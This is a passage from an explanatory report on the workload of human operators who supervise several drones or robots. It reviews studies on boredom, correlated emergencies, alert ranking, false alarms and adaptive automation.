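Keeping a second pilot on call uses up part of the saving in staff. If that pilot always sits in the second seat of the four-aircraft station, the unit has one pilot for every two aircraft. It could instead give each pilot two aircraft and keep both below the threshold on a quiet shift. If one aircraft has an emergency, either arrangement can leave one pilot with that aircraft and the other with the remaining three, but when the pilots start with two each, the second pilot already knows two of those three.

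A separate on-call pilot makes more sense if she can serve several stations. Each station then adds only a fraction of a pilot to the staff required, as long as the stations rarely need her at the same time.

### What became of the plan

In February 2014, the U.S. Air Force replaced the 2009 plan with *RPA Vector*. The new plan still projects that one pilot will control more aircraft as the technology improves, but it describes the use of multi-aircraft control as "mission and environment dependent." In the nearer term, it proposes a new workstation from which one crew could control several aircraft in transit.

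Its reason is that crews spent up to several hours controlling each aircraft on its way to or from the target area. This suggests that, two years after Mathewson's date for multi-aircraft control, each aircraft still normally had its own crew even in transit, one of the quietest parts of a mission.

Starting with transit fits McGrogan and Schneider's finding that aircraft in transit produced slightly less workload than those on quiet surveillance, but there is no sign that their thesis influenced the decision. The 2014 document says it balances the earlier ambitions against "the reality of constrained resources," so money may have mattered as much as workload.

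The Air Force later applied the idea to small drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the service published a plan for them, an officer named Baker said a pilot should be in charge of a fleet that could largely operate by itself. The Predator's limits need not apply to newer aircraft, because it had little automation and its designers intended it for one pilot at a time.

Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, supports this view, using the same software as McGrogan and Schneider to model a fighter pilot commanding more autonomous drones in an air battle. The pilot could successfully command up to three drones as well as their own aircraft against four enemies, with an acceptable workload. Workload still peaked during heavy communication, and messages might be late or incomplete during the fighting. The result shows how much autonomy can help, but a single air battle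 is a poor test of how an operator would handle a sudden emergency during a long patrol.

### When one cause affects several vehicles

An on-call pilot can serve several stations only if their emergencies rarely coincide. Suppose each of four aircraft needs a pilot's full attention 5 percent of the time. If their emergencies are independent, exactly one aircraft needs full attention 17 percent of the time, and two or more need it 1.4 percent of the time. All four would need a pilot at once for about three minutes in a year of continuous flying.

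Now suppose that storms affecting all four aircraft together account for a fifth of this time. Each aircraft still needs full attention 5 percent of the time, so the average load is unchanged. But all four now need a pilot at once at least 1 percent of the time, or 88 hours a year. A unit that looked only at each aircraft's record would not see the difference.

McGrogan and Schneider's results for whole shifts include no more than one dynamic tasking at a time, so they do not cover simultaneous events. In a separate run with two aircraft, one had a dynamic tasking while the other had an emergency. The pilot's workload score never fell below the threshold and peaked at more than four times that level. McGrogan and Schneider write that a pilot in this position would have to choose between failing the mission and possibly losing an aircraft. They did not simulate a full set of missions with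 three such events at once, because early models had already put the workload far beyond what a person could handle.

NASA researchers studied a milder shared event, a sudden airspace closure, in an experiment on drone deliveries. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson analysed data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated drones delivering food in San Diego. Each pilot completed four trials of about 15 minutes. Twice in each trial, part of a flight corridor closed, for example because the fire department needed it, and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones around the closed section.

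After each trial, the pilots rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Chandarana and colleagues then trained models to predict whether each rating would be high or low. The model for effort was right 76 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. It used the number of drones affected and the time the pilot took to send the first new route. The best models for mental demand, time pressure and frustration did not use the number of drones.

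This is modest evidence that a closure takes more effort when it affects more drones. The researchers tried every combination of predictors and reported the most accurate, so the predictions would probably be less accurate for new pilots. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots spoke their instructions to a researcher who operated the controls, so two people shared the work. The analysis does not show whether drones waited longer when four needed new routes.

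Shared causes have one advantage for the operator, because several vehicles may need the same response. In half the trials, the software responded to a closure by suggesting new routes for all the affected drones at once. If an operator needs a minute to reroute each drone by hand, the last of four waits three minutes before she starts on it, but if she can check and approve all four suggested routes in a minute, none has to wait for the others.

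But vehicles with the same problem may need slightly different solutions. The suggested routes in the NASA experiment did not account for terrain height. One of the two closures in each trial was near high terrain, and half of the drones it affected needed a change of altitude as well as a new route. A pilot who approved all the suggested routes without checking them would have left some drones with unsafe routes.

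Jamming is harder to deal with because it can cause problems for every vehicle and stop the operator from responding. The vehicles must operate without her until the link returns, when she may receive all their requests at once. In the swarm exercise described earlier, the commander's longest overload coincided with network failures.

An enemy can also time a surge by waiting until the operator is occupied with one aircraft before threatening the others, whereas storms and mechanical faults happen regardless of how busy she is. Records of quiet patrols are therefore a poor guide to how often several vehicles will need her attention at once in a war.

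Chandarana and colleagues suggest that software could detect when an operator is overloaded and recommend passing some of her drones to a colleague until her workload falls. This would work well if only her drones had a problem, but if a closure or a storm also affects the colleague's drones, he will be busy at the same time. A unit that relies on this help needs to know how many of its vehicles a single event could affect, and whether its reserve operators are already responsible for some of them.

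## Too little work: the objection from boredom

The first objection to spare capacity is that an operator with little to do may stop paying attention. If she is looking elsewhere when two aircraft need her, the unit can't use the spare capacity it paid for.

The objection rests on two ideas from psychology. Underload occurs when a task demands so little that the operator cannot keep her mind on it. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more signals, respond more slowly, or both, the longer one keeps watch. Tvaryanas writes that laboratory studies have found it as early as 20 to 35 minutes into a task. Early experiments with complex monitoring, such as air traffic control, found no decline, but later ones did. In two of the later experiments, people became slower to spot conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours.

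An operator can have spare capacity without being idle, as the coastal operator does when she scans her displays between requests. If her twelve requests an hour arrive at random, fewer than one in fifty of the gaps between them last longer than 20 minutes. With two requests an hour, about half of the gaps would last that long. Better autonomy moves operators towards the lower rate unless commanders assign them more vehicles.

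### Predator crews over a shift

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) quotes a Predator pilot who described his job as 10 percent action and 90 percent "sheer boredom," such as watching a house for 12 hours until someone walked out. Measurements from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada support his complaint. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) covers 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff working on Predator missions in April and May 2005. Tvaryanas, who worked on the study, reports that over an eight-hour shift their reaction times increased by 7.1 to 17.8 percent and their attention lapsed more often. He adds that 92 percent of the operators reported "moderate" to "total" boredom, though Hart attributes that figure to the pilots alone.

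The slower reactions matter less than the lapses, because an operator whose attention has lapsed may not react at all. An 18 percent increase lengthens a half-second reaction to 0.59 seconds, which makes no difference when an aircraft may wait minutes for help.

People who were more bored also responded more slowly, but tiredness could have caused both. The participants worked rotating shifts in a unit that had kept up a wartime pace for more than three years, and nearly 55 percent potentially met the criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work. The study therefore does not show how much quicker they would have been with more to do.

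### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Hart tested low workload more directly in an experiment at MIT. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets, and destroyed hostile ones once the participant approved. Participants sat three to a room, each with a second screen for their own use, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. The software prompted them to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

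The mission required participants to be busy for 1.87 percent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11.4 percent, or 27 minutes, because they also ordered searches and revised plans without being asked. Total busy time did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though one group had to review plans three times as often as another.

This extra work had mixed effects. Busier participants did better at finding targets and destroying hostile ones, but for each additional percentage point of time they were busy, the share of time that the vehicles tracked known targets was 0.64 percentage points lower. The software did most of the tracking by itself, and interruptions delayed it. Busier participants also gave less accurate answers to questions from the command centre.

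Hart estimated from video recordings that participants gave the screen their full attention 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else 22 percent of the time and ignored it 44 percent of the time. One slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention declined until the third hour and then levelled off.

*Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013), which apparently covers the same experiment, reports that reaction times to events produced by the system generally decreased over the four hours. So participants responded faster even though they were paying less attention, perhaps because they had become more practised.

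The article also reports that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The thesis, which may have used a slightly different score, puts three of the top five above that level. These are its figures for the best eight:

| Rank | Full attention | Divided attention | Distracted | Busy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
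| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |

*Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* concludes that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. The winner in the study hardly spoke and watched the screen. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant, but turned back to his vehicles 42 times an hour.

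The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The eight best performers were distracted for 41 percent of the time on average, hardly less than the 44 percent for all participants. When most people are distracted that much, some of the best performers will be too, whether or not their way of switching helps. The evidence for switching comes from a few people whom the researchers singled out after seeing the scores. Participants who spent more time giving the screen their full attention did tend to perform better, although the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

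The runner-up's routine would also be risky with short deadlines. An operator who turned back 42 times an hour, or once every 86 seconds, and only glanced at her screen would see a silent request with a thirty-second veto period about one time in three. She would need an alert she could hear from across the room.

### Bored but not idle

Underload can also occur when an operator has regular work. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students each supervised four aircraft and received about two simple tasks a minute. One main task was to count diamonds among other shapes. The other, which was harder, was to check whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a picture where friendly tanks looked almost the same. The software always recommended an answer, which was right 87 percent of the time for half of the students and 60 percent for the rest.

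With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. It fell less with the more reliable software, and students' accuracy held up better when they were counting diamonds. After the first 45 minutes, students left more images unopened. At the end they rated their workload at only 36 out of 100 and reported being much less engaged than before they started.

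The late recovery suggests that the students could still do the task but had stopped trying as hard. They could see the aircraft nearing the end of their routes, so they knew a final effort would be short. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a bored operator in reserve, because her ability may return when she has a reason to use it. However, she can't see an emergency coming in the same way, and she has to detect it before it can motivate her.

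### Three vehicles, five or nine

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University compared light and heavy loads in the same people. Twenty-four participants each watched three, five, seven and nine simulated self-driving cars in separate 15-minute trials. They only had to decide whether a stationary car needed help and, if it did, assign it to another operator, so the time needed to solve its problem did not affect the results.

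Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three cars, participants tended to micro-manage. They often misjudged which cars needed help and handed over some that could have continued by themselves.

Accounts of what happened with nine cars conflict. According to the paper's abstract, participants could manage temporary surges of up to nine "without significant performance degradation." Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. It also gives five as the most that one person can safely monitor, whereas the abstract includes seven in the best range. The abstract is the better guide because it summarises the statistical results, but a decline too small or too variable to reach significance could explain the difference.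 Although the abstract refers to surges, participants had nine cars for a whole trial, so the experiment does not show how they would have coped if four more had suddenly joined the five they were watching.

Participants supervising three cars were watching closely, and their mistakes came from acting too soon rather than from failures of vigilance. Each car had a stop that might require help about once every ten minutes, so with three cars one came up roughly every three minutes, along with many harmless stops. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found that the longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to a preference for doing something over waiting.

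Participants with only two robots in the maze experiment also interfered too early, and the busier participants at MIT disrupted the automatic tracking. An underloaded operator may therefore interfere too much as well as watch too little. Interference could do more harm than inattention when the software is usually right.

### Is there a best level of load?

Textbooks often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance best in the middle and poor at both ends. The curve goes back to the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which related performance to arousal, and later writers replaced arousal with workload. Hart points out that research had found steep drops in performance only at high workload, so the low-workload side of the curve was largely an assumption.

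The Coventry experiment supports the curve best, because the same people did the same job at several levels of load and did better at the middle levels. But it covers a narrow range, and its trials ended before 20 minutes, when the vigilance decrement usually begins. The Predator study and the simulation with 131 students show that performance can decline during undemanding work, but neither included a busier group, so they cannot show that more work would have helped.

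Hart's experiment was meant to test the low-workload side of the curve, but it could not do so as planned because the three groups made themselves equally busy. Hart acknowledges this in the results section of the thesis but concludes that the curve does not hold, based on a comparison with an earlier experiment in which participants were busy 30 to 70 percent of the time. The participants with little to do, who were busy 5 to 18 percent of the time, achieved both the highest and the lowest scores.

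The comparison is uneven because the low-workload participants had only two hostile targets to destroy, while those in the busier experiment had five. The low-workload participants also already knew the interface from an earlier experiment, according to their consent form. More than a third of them destroyed every hostile target and nobody in the busier experiment did, but that difference may owe as much to practice and fewer targets as to free time.

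The poor scores are harder to dismiss. Five of the 30 participants destroyed neither target in four hours, while the worst four in the busier experiment each destroyed one. Low workload may widen the range of performance more than it lowers the average. A curve of averages would hide this, but a commander has to plan for the possibility that the operator on watch will do as badly as those five.

Records from air traffic control also appear to support the left-hand side, but the evidence Hart cites is a share of errors, not an error rate. In the study, a high percentage of American controllers' errors of planning or attention occurred when traffic was simple. If controllers spent 70 percent of their hours in simple traffic and made 60 percent of their errors there, they would have made about a third fewer errors per hour than in complex traffic.

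These results are a reason to avoid nearly empty watches, but they are weak evidence against ordinary spare capacity. The MIT participants had required work for about 2 percent of the time, while the case for spare capacity concerns operators who are busy close to 70 percent of the time, the level at which delays become troublesome. There is little evidence on workloads between these levels, and Nehme's results at low utilisation were inconsistent.

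None of this research measures how well an operator handles a sudden surge after a long quiet period, which is the core of the objection. At MIT, targets appeared a few at a time, and the Coventry participants knew something would happen every few minutes.

### Keeping free time usable

The most direct reply to the objection is to give operators other work that they can drop at once. The coastal operator could review stored images or draft the next day's search plan between requests. This would keep her busier without making any aircraft wait, as long as she could stop partway through and still see and hear her alerts. The work should not involve changing the orders of vehicles that are doing well, because doing so harmed tracking at MIT.

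Researchers have not yet shown that this works over a full watch. The MIT participants chose their own extra tasks, so those who did more may simply have been more conscientious. Studies of automated driving also give some reason for doubt. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) notes that side tasks can temporarily help drivers avoid underload, but that many of these tasks do not keep drivers mentally engaged for long. Hart proposed software that would hand tasks back to the operator when her workload fell too low, but did not test it.

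Another MIT experiment did test a remedy. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to get operators to switch attention as the runner-up in the political debate had done. Nine people each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes reminding them to look at the screen and one without. The chimes sounded more often, then less often, in a regular cycle. The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants were confused to hear a reminder when they were already working.

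This was a weak test because the participants hardly needed reminding. They were distracted only 12 percent of the time, and they kept themselves busy for 14.6 percent of it, although the mission required only 2.1 percent. The most distracted participant scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues take this as a sign that chimes could help people like him, but his own score was lower with chimes than without. The session with chimes was also his first, so inexperience could have hidden a benefit, and one person's results are too little evidence to show whether chimes help.

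Choosing people who tolerate boredom has little support either. In the same experiment, the best and worst performers scored the same on a questionnaire about how easily they became bored. Personality did not predict the 131 students' performance.

Better information can reduce unnecessary intervention. The display in the Coventry experiment normally turned a car's border amber after the car had stood still for 10 seconds, to show that the system had registered the stop. When Bogg and Birrell left out this signal, participants intervened more often, both in stops that would have resolved themselves and in stops that might have required help. The signal could therefore cause an operator to wait too long when something is wrong.

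Tvaryanas recommends change, in the form of breaks, rest pauses or split shifts, as one of the best ways to counter the vigilance decrement. The proposal comes from research on other kinds of monitoring. Breaks may help mainly by relieving boredom. If so, an hour of different work might help as much as an hour of rest.

Some of the evidence on watch length comes from the Army. In *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*, four two-person crews each flew three simulated missions of 8 to 10 hours. Their performance did not decline during a mission or from one mission day to the next, but there were signs of problems at night. Tvaryanas describes what is probably the same research and adds a comparison with three-hour flights. At night, crews on the long flights detected and recognised targets less well and reacted more slowly, while crews on the short flights showed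 no such change. These results give some support for short watches at night, but less for short watches during the day.

The best length for a watch is uncertain. Tvaryanas cites a recommendation to keep continuous monitoring below four hours, but attention in the MIT experiment fell well before then, and the students' accuracy began to slip after 45 minutes. An eight-hour shift would need ten changeovers if the operator were replaced every 45 minutes, and three if she were replaced every two hours. Each changeover brings in someone who knows less about the vehicles than the person leaving.

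## Deciding which alert comes first

An alert is a signal from the software that something may need the operator's attention. When two alerts arrive together, she has to decide which to deal with first. The choice depends on urgency, which is how soon harm will occur if nobody acts, and on importance, which is how bad that harm will be.

Urgency and importance can conflict. Suppose North's recorder will overwrite useful video in two minutes, while West has a slow fuel leak and must turn back within 20 minutes to get home. Saving the video takes one minute and dealing with West takes five. An operator who ranked alerts by importance alone would deal with West first and lose the video unnecessarily, since West can safely wait a minute. If she ranked by urgency alone and small problems kept arriving, she might not turn to West until it had three minutes left, which is less time than she needs.

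Even researchers can find it hard to settle on one order of priority. In *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) describe an experiment with four simulated aircraft that sometimes drifted off course or fell behind schedule for a target. They write that late arrivals had the higher priority, but the priority list participants saw throughout the experiment ranked course deviations higher.

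### Cost of delay per minute of work

Some problems get steadily worse while they wait. For these, the operator can divide the harm from each minute of delay by the number of minutes the task takes, and start with the highest result.

Suppose East, which has found a suspicious vessel, loses 6 points for each minute it waits, and South, which needs a new route, loses 2. East's task takes six minutes and South's takes one. If the operator starts with East, South waits six minutes and loses 12 points. If she starts with South, East waits one minute and loses 6. She should therefore help South first, even though East's problem matters more.

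In general, if tasks A and B cost c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> per minute of delay and take t<sub>A</sub> and t<sub>B</sub> minutes, doing A first costs c<sub>B</sub> × t<sub>A</sub> and doing B first costs c<sub>A</sub> × t<sub>B</sub>. A should go first when

c<sub>A</sub> / t<sub>A</sub> > c<sub>B</sub> / t<sub>B</sub>

This is Smith's rule, from 1956. If all tasks take the same time, only the loss from delay matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies this version to a person answering questions from several AI agents, and adds that an agent may find the answer itself after asking. Vehicles can also resolve some of their own problems. If South would probably find a new route within a minute anyway, the expected loss from leaving it alone is lower, and it may be better to handle East first after all.

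### Where the rule fails

Smith's rule assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm, which is wrong for a hard deadline. During a thirty-second veto period, waiting does no harm until the last moment the operator can still respond. After that, the loss is complete and further delay doesn't add to it.

Always taking the nearest deadline first can also fail. In an example from Lim and colleagues, an operator needs three seconds for each task, and one aircraft has two seconds left while another has four. If she starts with the first, she loses both, so she should give it up and save the second. But if the aircraft have four and seven seconds left, she can save both by taking the nearer deadline first.

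The operator may not know how long a request will take until she has started it. Suppose nine in ten requests take one minute and the tenth takes eleven, so the average is two. If she has worked on a request for a minute without finishing, she knows that ten minutes remain. Its cost of delay per minute of expected work is now a fifth of what it was at the start, so it may be better to switch to another vehicle. But she also has to count the time she will need to reorient herself when she comes back.

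The rule also depends on accurate labels. A low fuel reading may mean a leak or a faulty gauge, and the software has to assign a priority before anyone knows which.

### Can good ranking replace spare capacity?

A commander might argue that an operator can be almost fully busy without harm if urgent alerts always go first, because only tasks that can wait will be delayed. Queueing theory supports part of this argument.

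Suppose the operator finishes the task in hand and then takes any urgent alert before the ordinary requests. The other assumptions are those of the basic waiting formula, where s is the mean task time and ρ is total utilisation. If urgent alerts take a share u of her time, the mean waits are

urgent wait = s × ρ / (1 − u)

ordinary wait = s × ρ / ((1 − u) × (1 − ρ))

The term s × ρ is the average time left on the task in progress when an alert arrives, counting zero if the operator is free. Dividing it by 1 − u allows for other urgent alerts already in the queue. An ordinary request also waits for earlier ordinary requests and for urgent alerts that arrive in the meantime, so its wait depends on 1 − ρ as well.

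With two-minute tasks and urgent alerts taking 10 percent of her time, the results are as follows.

| Total utilisation | Mean wait without ranking | Urgent wait | Ordinary wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.7 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 70 to 90 percent adds less than half a minute to the wait for urgent alerts, so the commander is right that ranking protects them. But the same increase almost quadruples the wait for ordinary requests. When urgent and ordinary tasks take equally long, ranking does not reduce the average wait across all requests, which is still 18 minutes at 90 percent utilisation. Some ordinary requests will also become urgent during a 20-minute wait, as West's fuel leak would.

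Missed deadlines increase more than the urgent wait does. The share of urgent alerts that wait longer than thirty seconds rises from 56 percent at 70 percent utilisation to 72 percent at 90 percent. Ranking works much better if the operator can drop an ordinary task at once, as the image reviewer described earlier can. The mean urgent wait is then 13 seconds, and 8 percent of urgent alerts wait longer than thirty seconds, however many ordinary requests she has.

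Ranking protects urgent alerts less as they become more common. If the operator is busy 90 percent of the time, spends half of her total time on urgent alerts, and finishes each task before starting the next, urgent alerts wait 3.6 minutes on average. If every alert is urgent, the average wait is 18 minutes, the same as without ranking.

Labelling an urgent alert as ordinary delays it more when the operator is busy. Suppose the software mislabels one urgent alert in five this way. Urgent alerts, including the mislabelled ones, then wait an average of 2.2 minutes at 70 percent utilisation but 5.5 minutes at 90 percent, because each mislabelled alert joins a queue with a wait of nearly 20 minutes. Spare capacity therefore limits the harm from a wrong label, which ranking alone cannot do.

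Ranking alerts also takes attention, which a saturated operator may not have. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that overloaded participants in their four-aircraft experiment failed to prioritise correctly. Some simplified the task by ignoring part of the fleet. One participant concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, left one circling for almost five minutes, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a threat area. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an operator can do better by choosing which aircraft to neglect than by attending to all of them late.

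In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) found that only three of 16 participants given eight simulated robots chose to use fewer, although average scores were higher with teams of four to six robots.

### False alarms and alert floods

False alerts can also use up an operator's spare capacity. Suppose the coastal aircraft examine 200 vessels an hour, of which two need attention. Their software flags 95 percent of the vessels that matter and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The operator receives about 12 alerts an hour, ten of them false. If she needs a minute to check each one, the alerts take up 20 percent of her time.

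A stricter setting might flag 80 percent of the important vessels and only 1 percent of the others. The operator would then receive fewer than four alerts an hour, which would take 6 percent of her time, but the software would miss one additional important vessel about every three hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what she does with the time she saves and how much harm a missed vessel could do.

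Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, handle this trade-off with two confidence thresholds. In their simulated search for missing people, a drone that is highly confident it has found someone stops and waits for the operator. If it is moderately confident, it searches the spot more closely and sends an alert that expires if the operator is too busy to look. After that, the drone pursues the sighting only if the closer search raises its confidence. The operator can therefore check doubtful sightings when she has time, without the drones having to wait for her to do so.

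Barr and colleagues also simulated continuations of eight operators' real missions with both thresholds raised, lowered or unchanged. Raising the thresholds led to the most targets found for five operators, and leaving them unchanged was best for the other three. Although these results are simulated, they show how a less sensitive detector can help operators find more targets, because false alarms use up attention that operators need to confirm real ones.

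An alert flood occurs when alerts arrive faster than the operator can sort them. One cause can produce many alerts. If a radio relay fails and each of four aircraft sends five messages about lost video, position and commands, the operator has 20 alerts to read. Reading them at four seconds each takes 80 seconds, so a 30-second veto period would expire before she had decided where to start. Software could combine the 20 alerts into one about the relay, as long as it kept unrelated alerts, such as one about a fuel leak, separate.

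Barr and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in a preliminary test that put drone messages and the software's advice in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to answer the many drone alerts and often missed important advice, so the team put both in one colour-coded list. Hiding information is not a safe alternative. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone computing, warns that current interfaces either overwhelm operators with data or hide critical uncertainty until failures spread.

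### Alerts that go unnoticed

Van Berkel, Skov and Merritt found that people supervising several robots were more likely to look at alerts that the display showed explicitly. But drawing attention to one problem can take it away from another.

The change blindness experiment described earlier comes from Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Participants noticed 35 percent of the map changes while working with the aircraft, but only 13 percent during the flashing. The flashing may not explain the whole difference, because participants also had a different task when the ground vehicle stopped.

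Sounds can also mask each other. In an earlier study that Donmez and colleagues describe, one continuous sound showed how far an aircraft had drifted off course, and a beep signalled a late arrival. Participants responded to late arrivals most slowly with this combination, probably because the continuous sound drowned out the beep.

Donmez and colleagues therefore tried alerts that participants could feel, using a vibrating wristband for course deviations and an inflatable vest for late arrivals. In one version, the vest filled four, six or eight air bladders to show whether the target had low, medium or high priority. Most participants said they noticed the vest but could not tell the priority levels apart.

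In the same version, the wristband buzzed throughout the mission, and more strongly as an aircraft drifted further off course. Participants corrected the course about 2.5 seconds sooner than with a single buzz at a fixed threshold. This may partly be because the buzzing grew stronger before an aircraft reached the threshold, which gave earlier warning. Most participants still preferred the single buzz. The test produced usable data from only 12 participants and was too short to show whether they would get used to the constant vibration or stop paying attention to it.

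Some participants waited for a vibration and only then looked at the screen to confirm the problem. This saves effort as long as the alerts work, but if a sensor fails and sends no alert, nobody is watching the screen. An operator who relies on alerts this way may appear to have plenty of spare capacity while doing none of the monitoring meant to fill it.

### Letting software choose the next vehicle

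Crandall and colleagues used the maze game described earlier to test whether software could direct operators' attention better than the operators could themselves. From recordings of earlier players, they built a model of how long each task took and how robots behaved when left alone. The software then searched for the best order of priorities for each minute of the mission. It recommended, for example, that operators give low priority to sending more robots into the maze in the last three minutes. The model predicted that following these priorities would raise the average score by almost three points.

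Twelve people each supervised eight robots in three ways. They chose robots themselves, received highlighted recommendations, or pressed a "Next" button and worked on whichever robot the software selected. The average score was lowest when the software chose, but the scores did not differ significantly.

Participants spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the software chose it than when they chose for themselves. Crandall and colleagues attribute this partly to the time participants needed to work out the robot's situation. An operator who selects a vehicle has usually already started thinking about its problem, so dictating the order can make switching take longer. But participants reported lower workload when the software chose, presumably because they had one fewer decision to make.

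The model was also fragile. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut visual search time from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original predictions wrong. In a military control station, software updates, mission changes and differences between operators could have similar effects.

Eight of the 12 participants liked the highlighted recommendations best. They followed them about 60 percent of the time, whereas their choices matched the software's 50 percent of the time when they saw no recommendations. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might have missed. The recommendations did not significantly improve scores, but they let participants use knowledge the software lacked.

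Lim and colleagues had slightly better results with an adaptive ground station. Thirty people supervised six simulated aircraft and had to find or attack targets before each aircraft left its area. The adaptive version used the participant's gaze and average task time to recommend the next aircraft. It also displayed the time each aircraft had left, with a colour change when little remained. With the adaptive version, participants finished each task 8 percent faster and their success rate rose from 88.4 to 90.4 percent, or about three more successes in 170 tasks.

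The ranking may not have caused this improvement, because the new station added all of these features at once. Participants rated the colour change on the control panels most helpful and the recommended aircraft much less helpful. The paper lists the ordinary station first in its procedure but reports a random order in its results. If everyone used the ordinary station first, practice could explain part of the gain.

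A model from the US Naval Research Laboratory had a larger effect. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) used eye movements and the time available to predict when an operator would fail to keep an aircraft from damage in a hazard area. The software alerted the operator only at those times, which halved the damage rate compared with a version without alerts.

This approach could reduce unnecessary alerts, because an operator who is already dealing with a hazard does not need a warning about it. But comparing the approach with having no alerts does not show how much the prediction contributed. A simple alarm that sounded whenever an aircraft approached a hazard might have prevented as much damage, though it would probably have interrupted the operator more often.

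### Automation that adapts to the operator

Software can also take over some of the work when the operator falls behind. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with 16 people who each completed twelve five-minute missions. Participants identified targets in an aircraft's video, helped a ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio messages and watched for changes on a map. In some missions they did all four tasks themselves. In others, software took over target identification halfway through, either every time or only if they had missed more than half of the map changes so far.

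| Target identification in the second half | Map changes noticed | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| By software in every mission | 42.9% | 32.5 |
| By software if the participant fell behind | 57.8% | 23.8 |

When software relieved participants of one task, the share of changes they noticed on the map nearly doubled, even when the software helped regardless of how well they were doing. This is good evidence for spare capacity, because the software did not point out the changes or rank any alerts, but only freed attention for participants to use elsewhere.

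The evidence that adapting the help made a further difference is harder to interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues report a 54 percent improvement over fixed automation, but the adaptive figure, 57.8, is only about 35 percent higher than the fixed one, 42.9. Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the adaptive software took over in 60 of the 64 missions, at about the same moment as the fixed version. Because participants received almost identical help, something other than its timing may explain most of the difference.

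A real control station would also need a different way to tell when the operator was falling behind. The experimenters had planted the changes themselves, so they could count how many participants missed. Software on a live mission would have to plant its own test events, which would give the operator more to do, or rely on indirect signs such as eye movements.

### AI that learns when to ask for help

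Researchers have recently tried to stop unnecessary alerts before they reach the operator. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test with 20 people who each supervised one four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking objects it had detected. An ordinary alarm sounded when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The AI version was trained on 134 simulated missions to estimate whether the robot could make progress alone and whether human help was likely to improve matters.

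| Ten-minute session | Alerts | Area explored | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | None | 569 m² | 51.5 |
| Fixed alarm | 17.0 | 596 m² | 43.8 |
| AI filter | 10.7 | 678 m² | 39.5 |

With the AI filter, 63 percent of alerts led the participant to step in and the robot to make progress, compared with 47 percent with the fixed alarm. These rates and the number of alerts imply that unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four per session, while successful ones fell only from about eight to seven, so the filter mostly removed alerts that would have achieved little. But participants did not rate its alerts as significantly more useful or trust the robot more.

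These results are promising for a supervisor with other work to do, but the filter was designed to explore more ground. It sent requests for help more often when it predicted that help would work. The operator of a military aircraft may need an alert about an engine failure even if she cannot fix it, because she has to warn people below or send a replacement aircraft.

The test also did not require the software to rank alerts from different vehicles. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the problem of teams of robots competing for one person's attention. If each robot determined separately when to alert the operator, all of them could send justified alerts in the same minute, and the operator would still have to choose between them.

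## Handing vehicles from one operator to another

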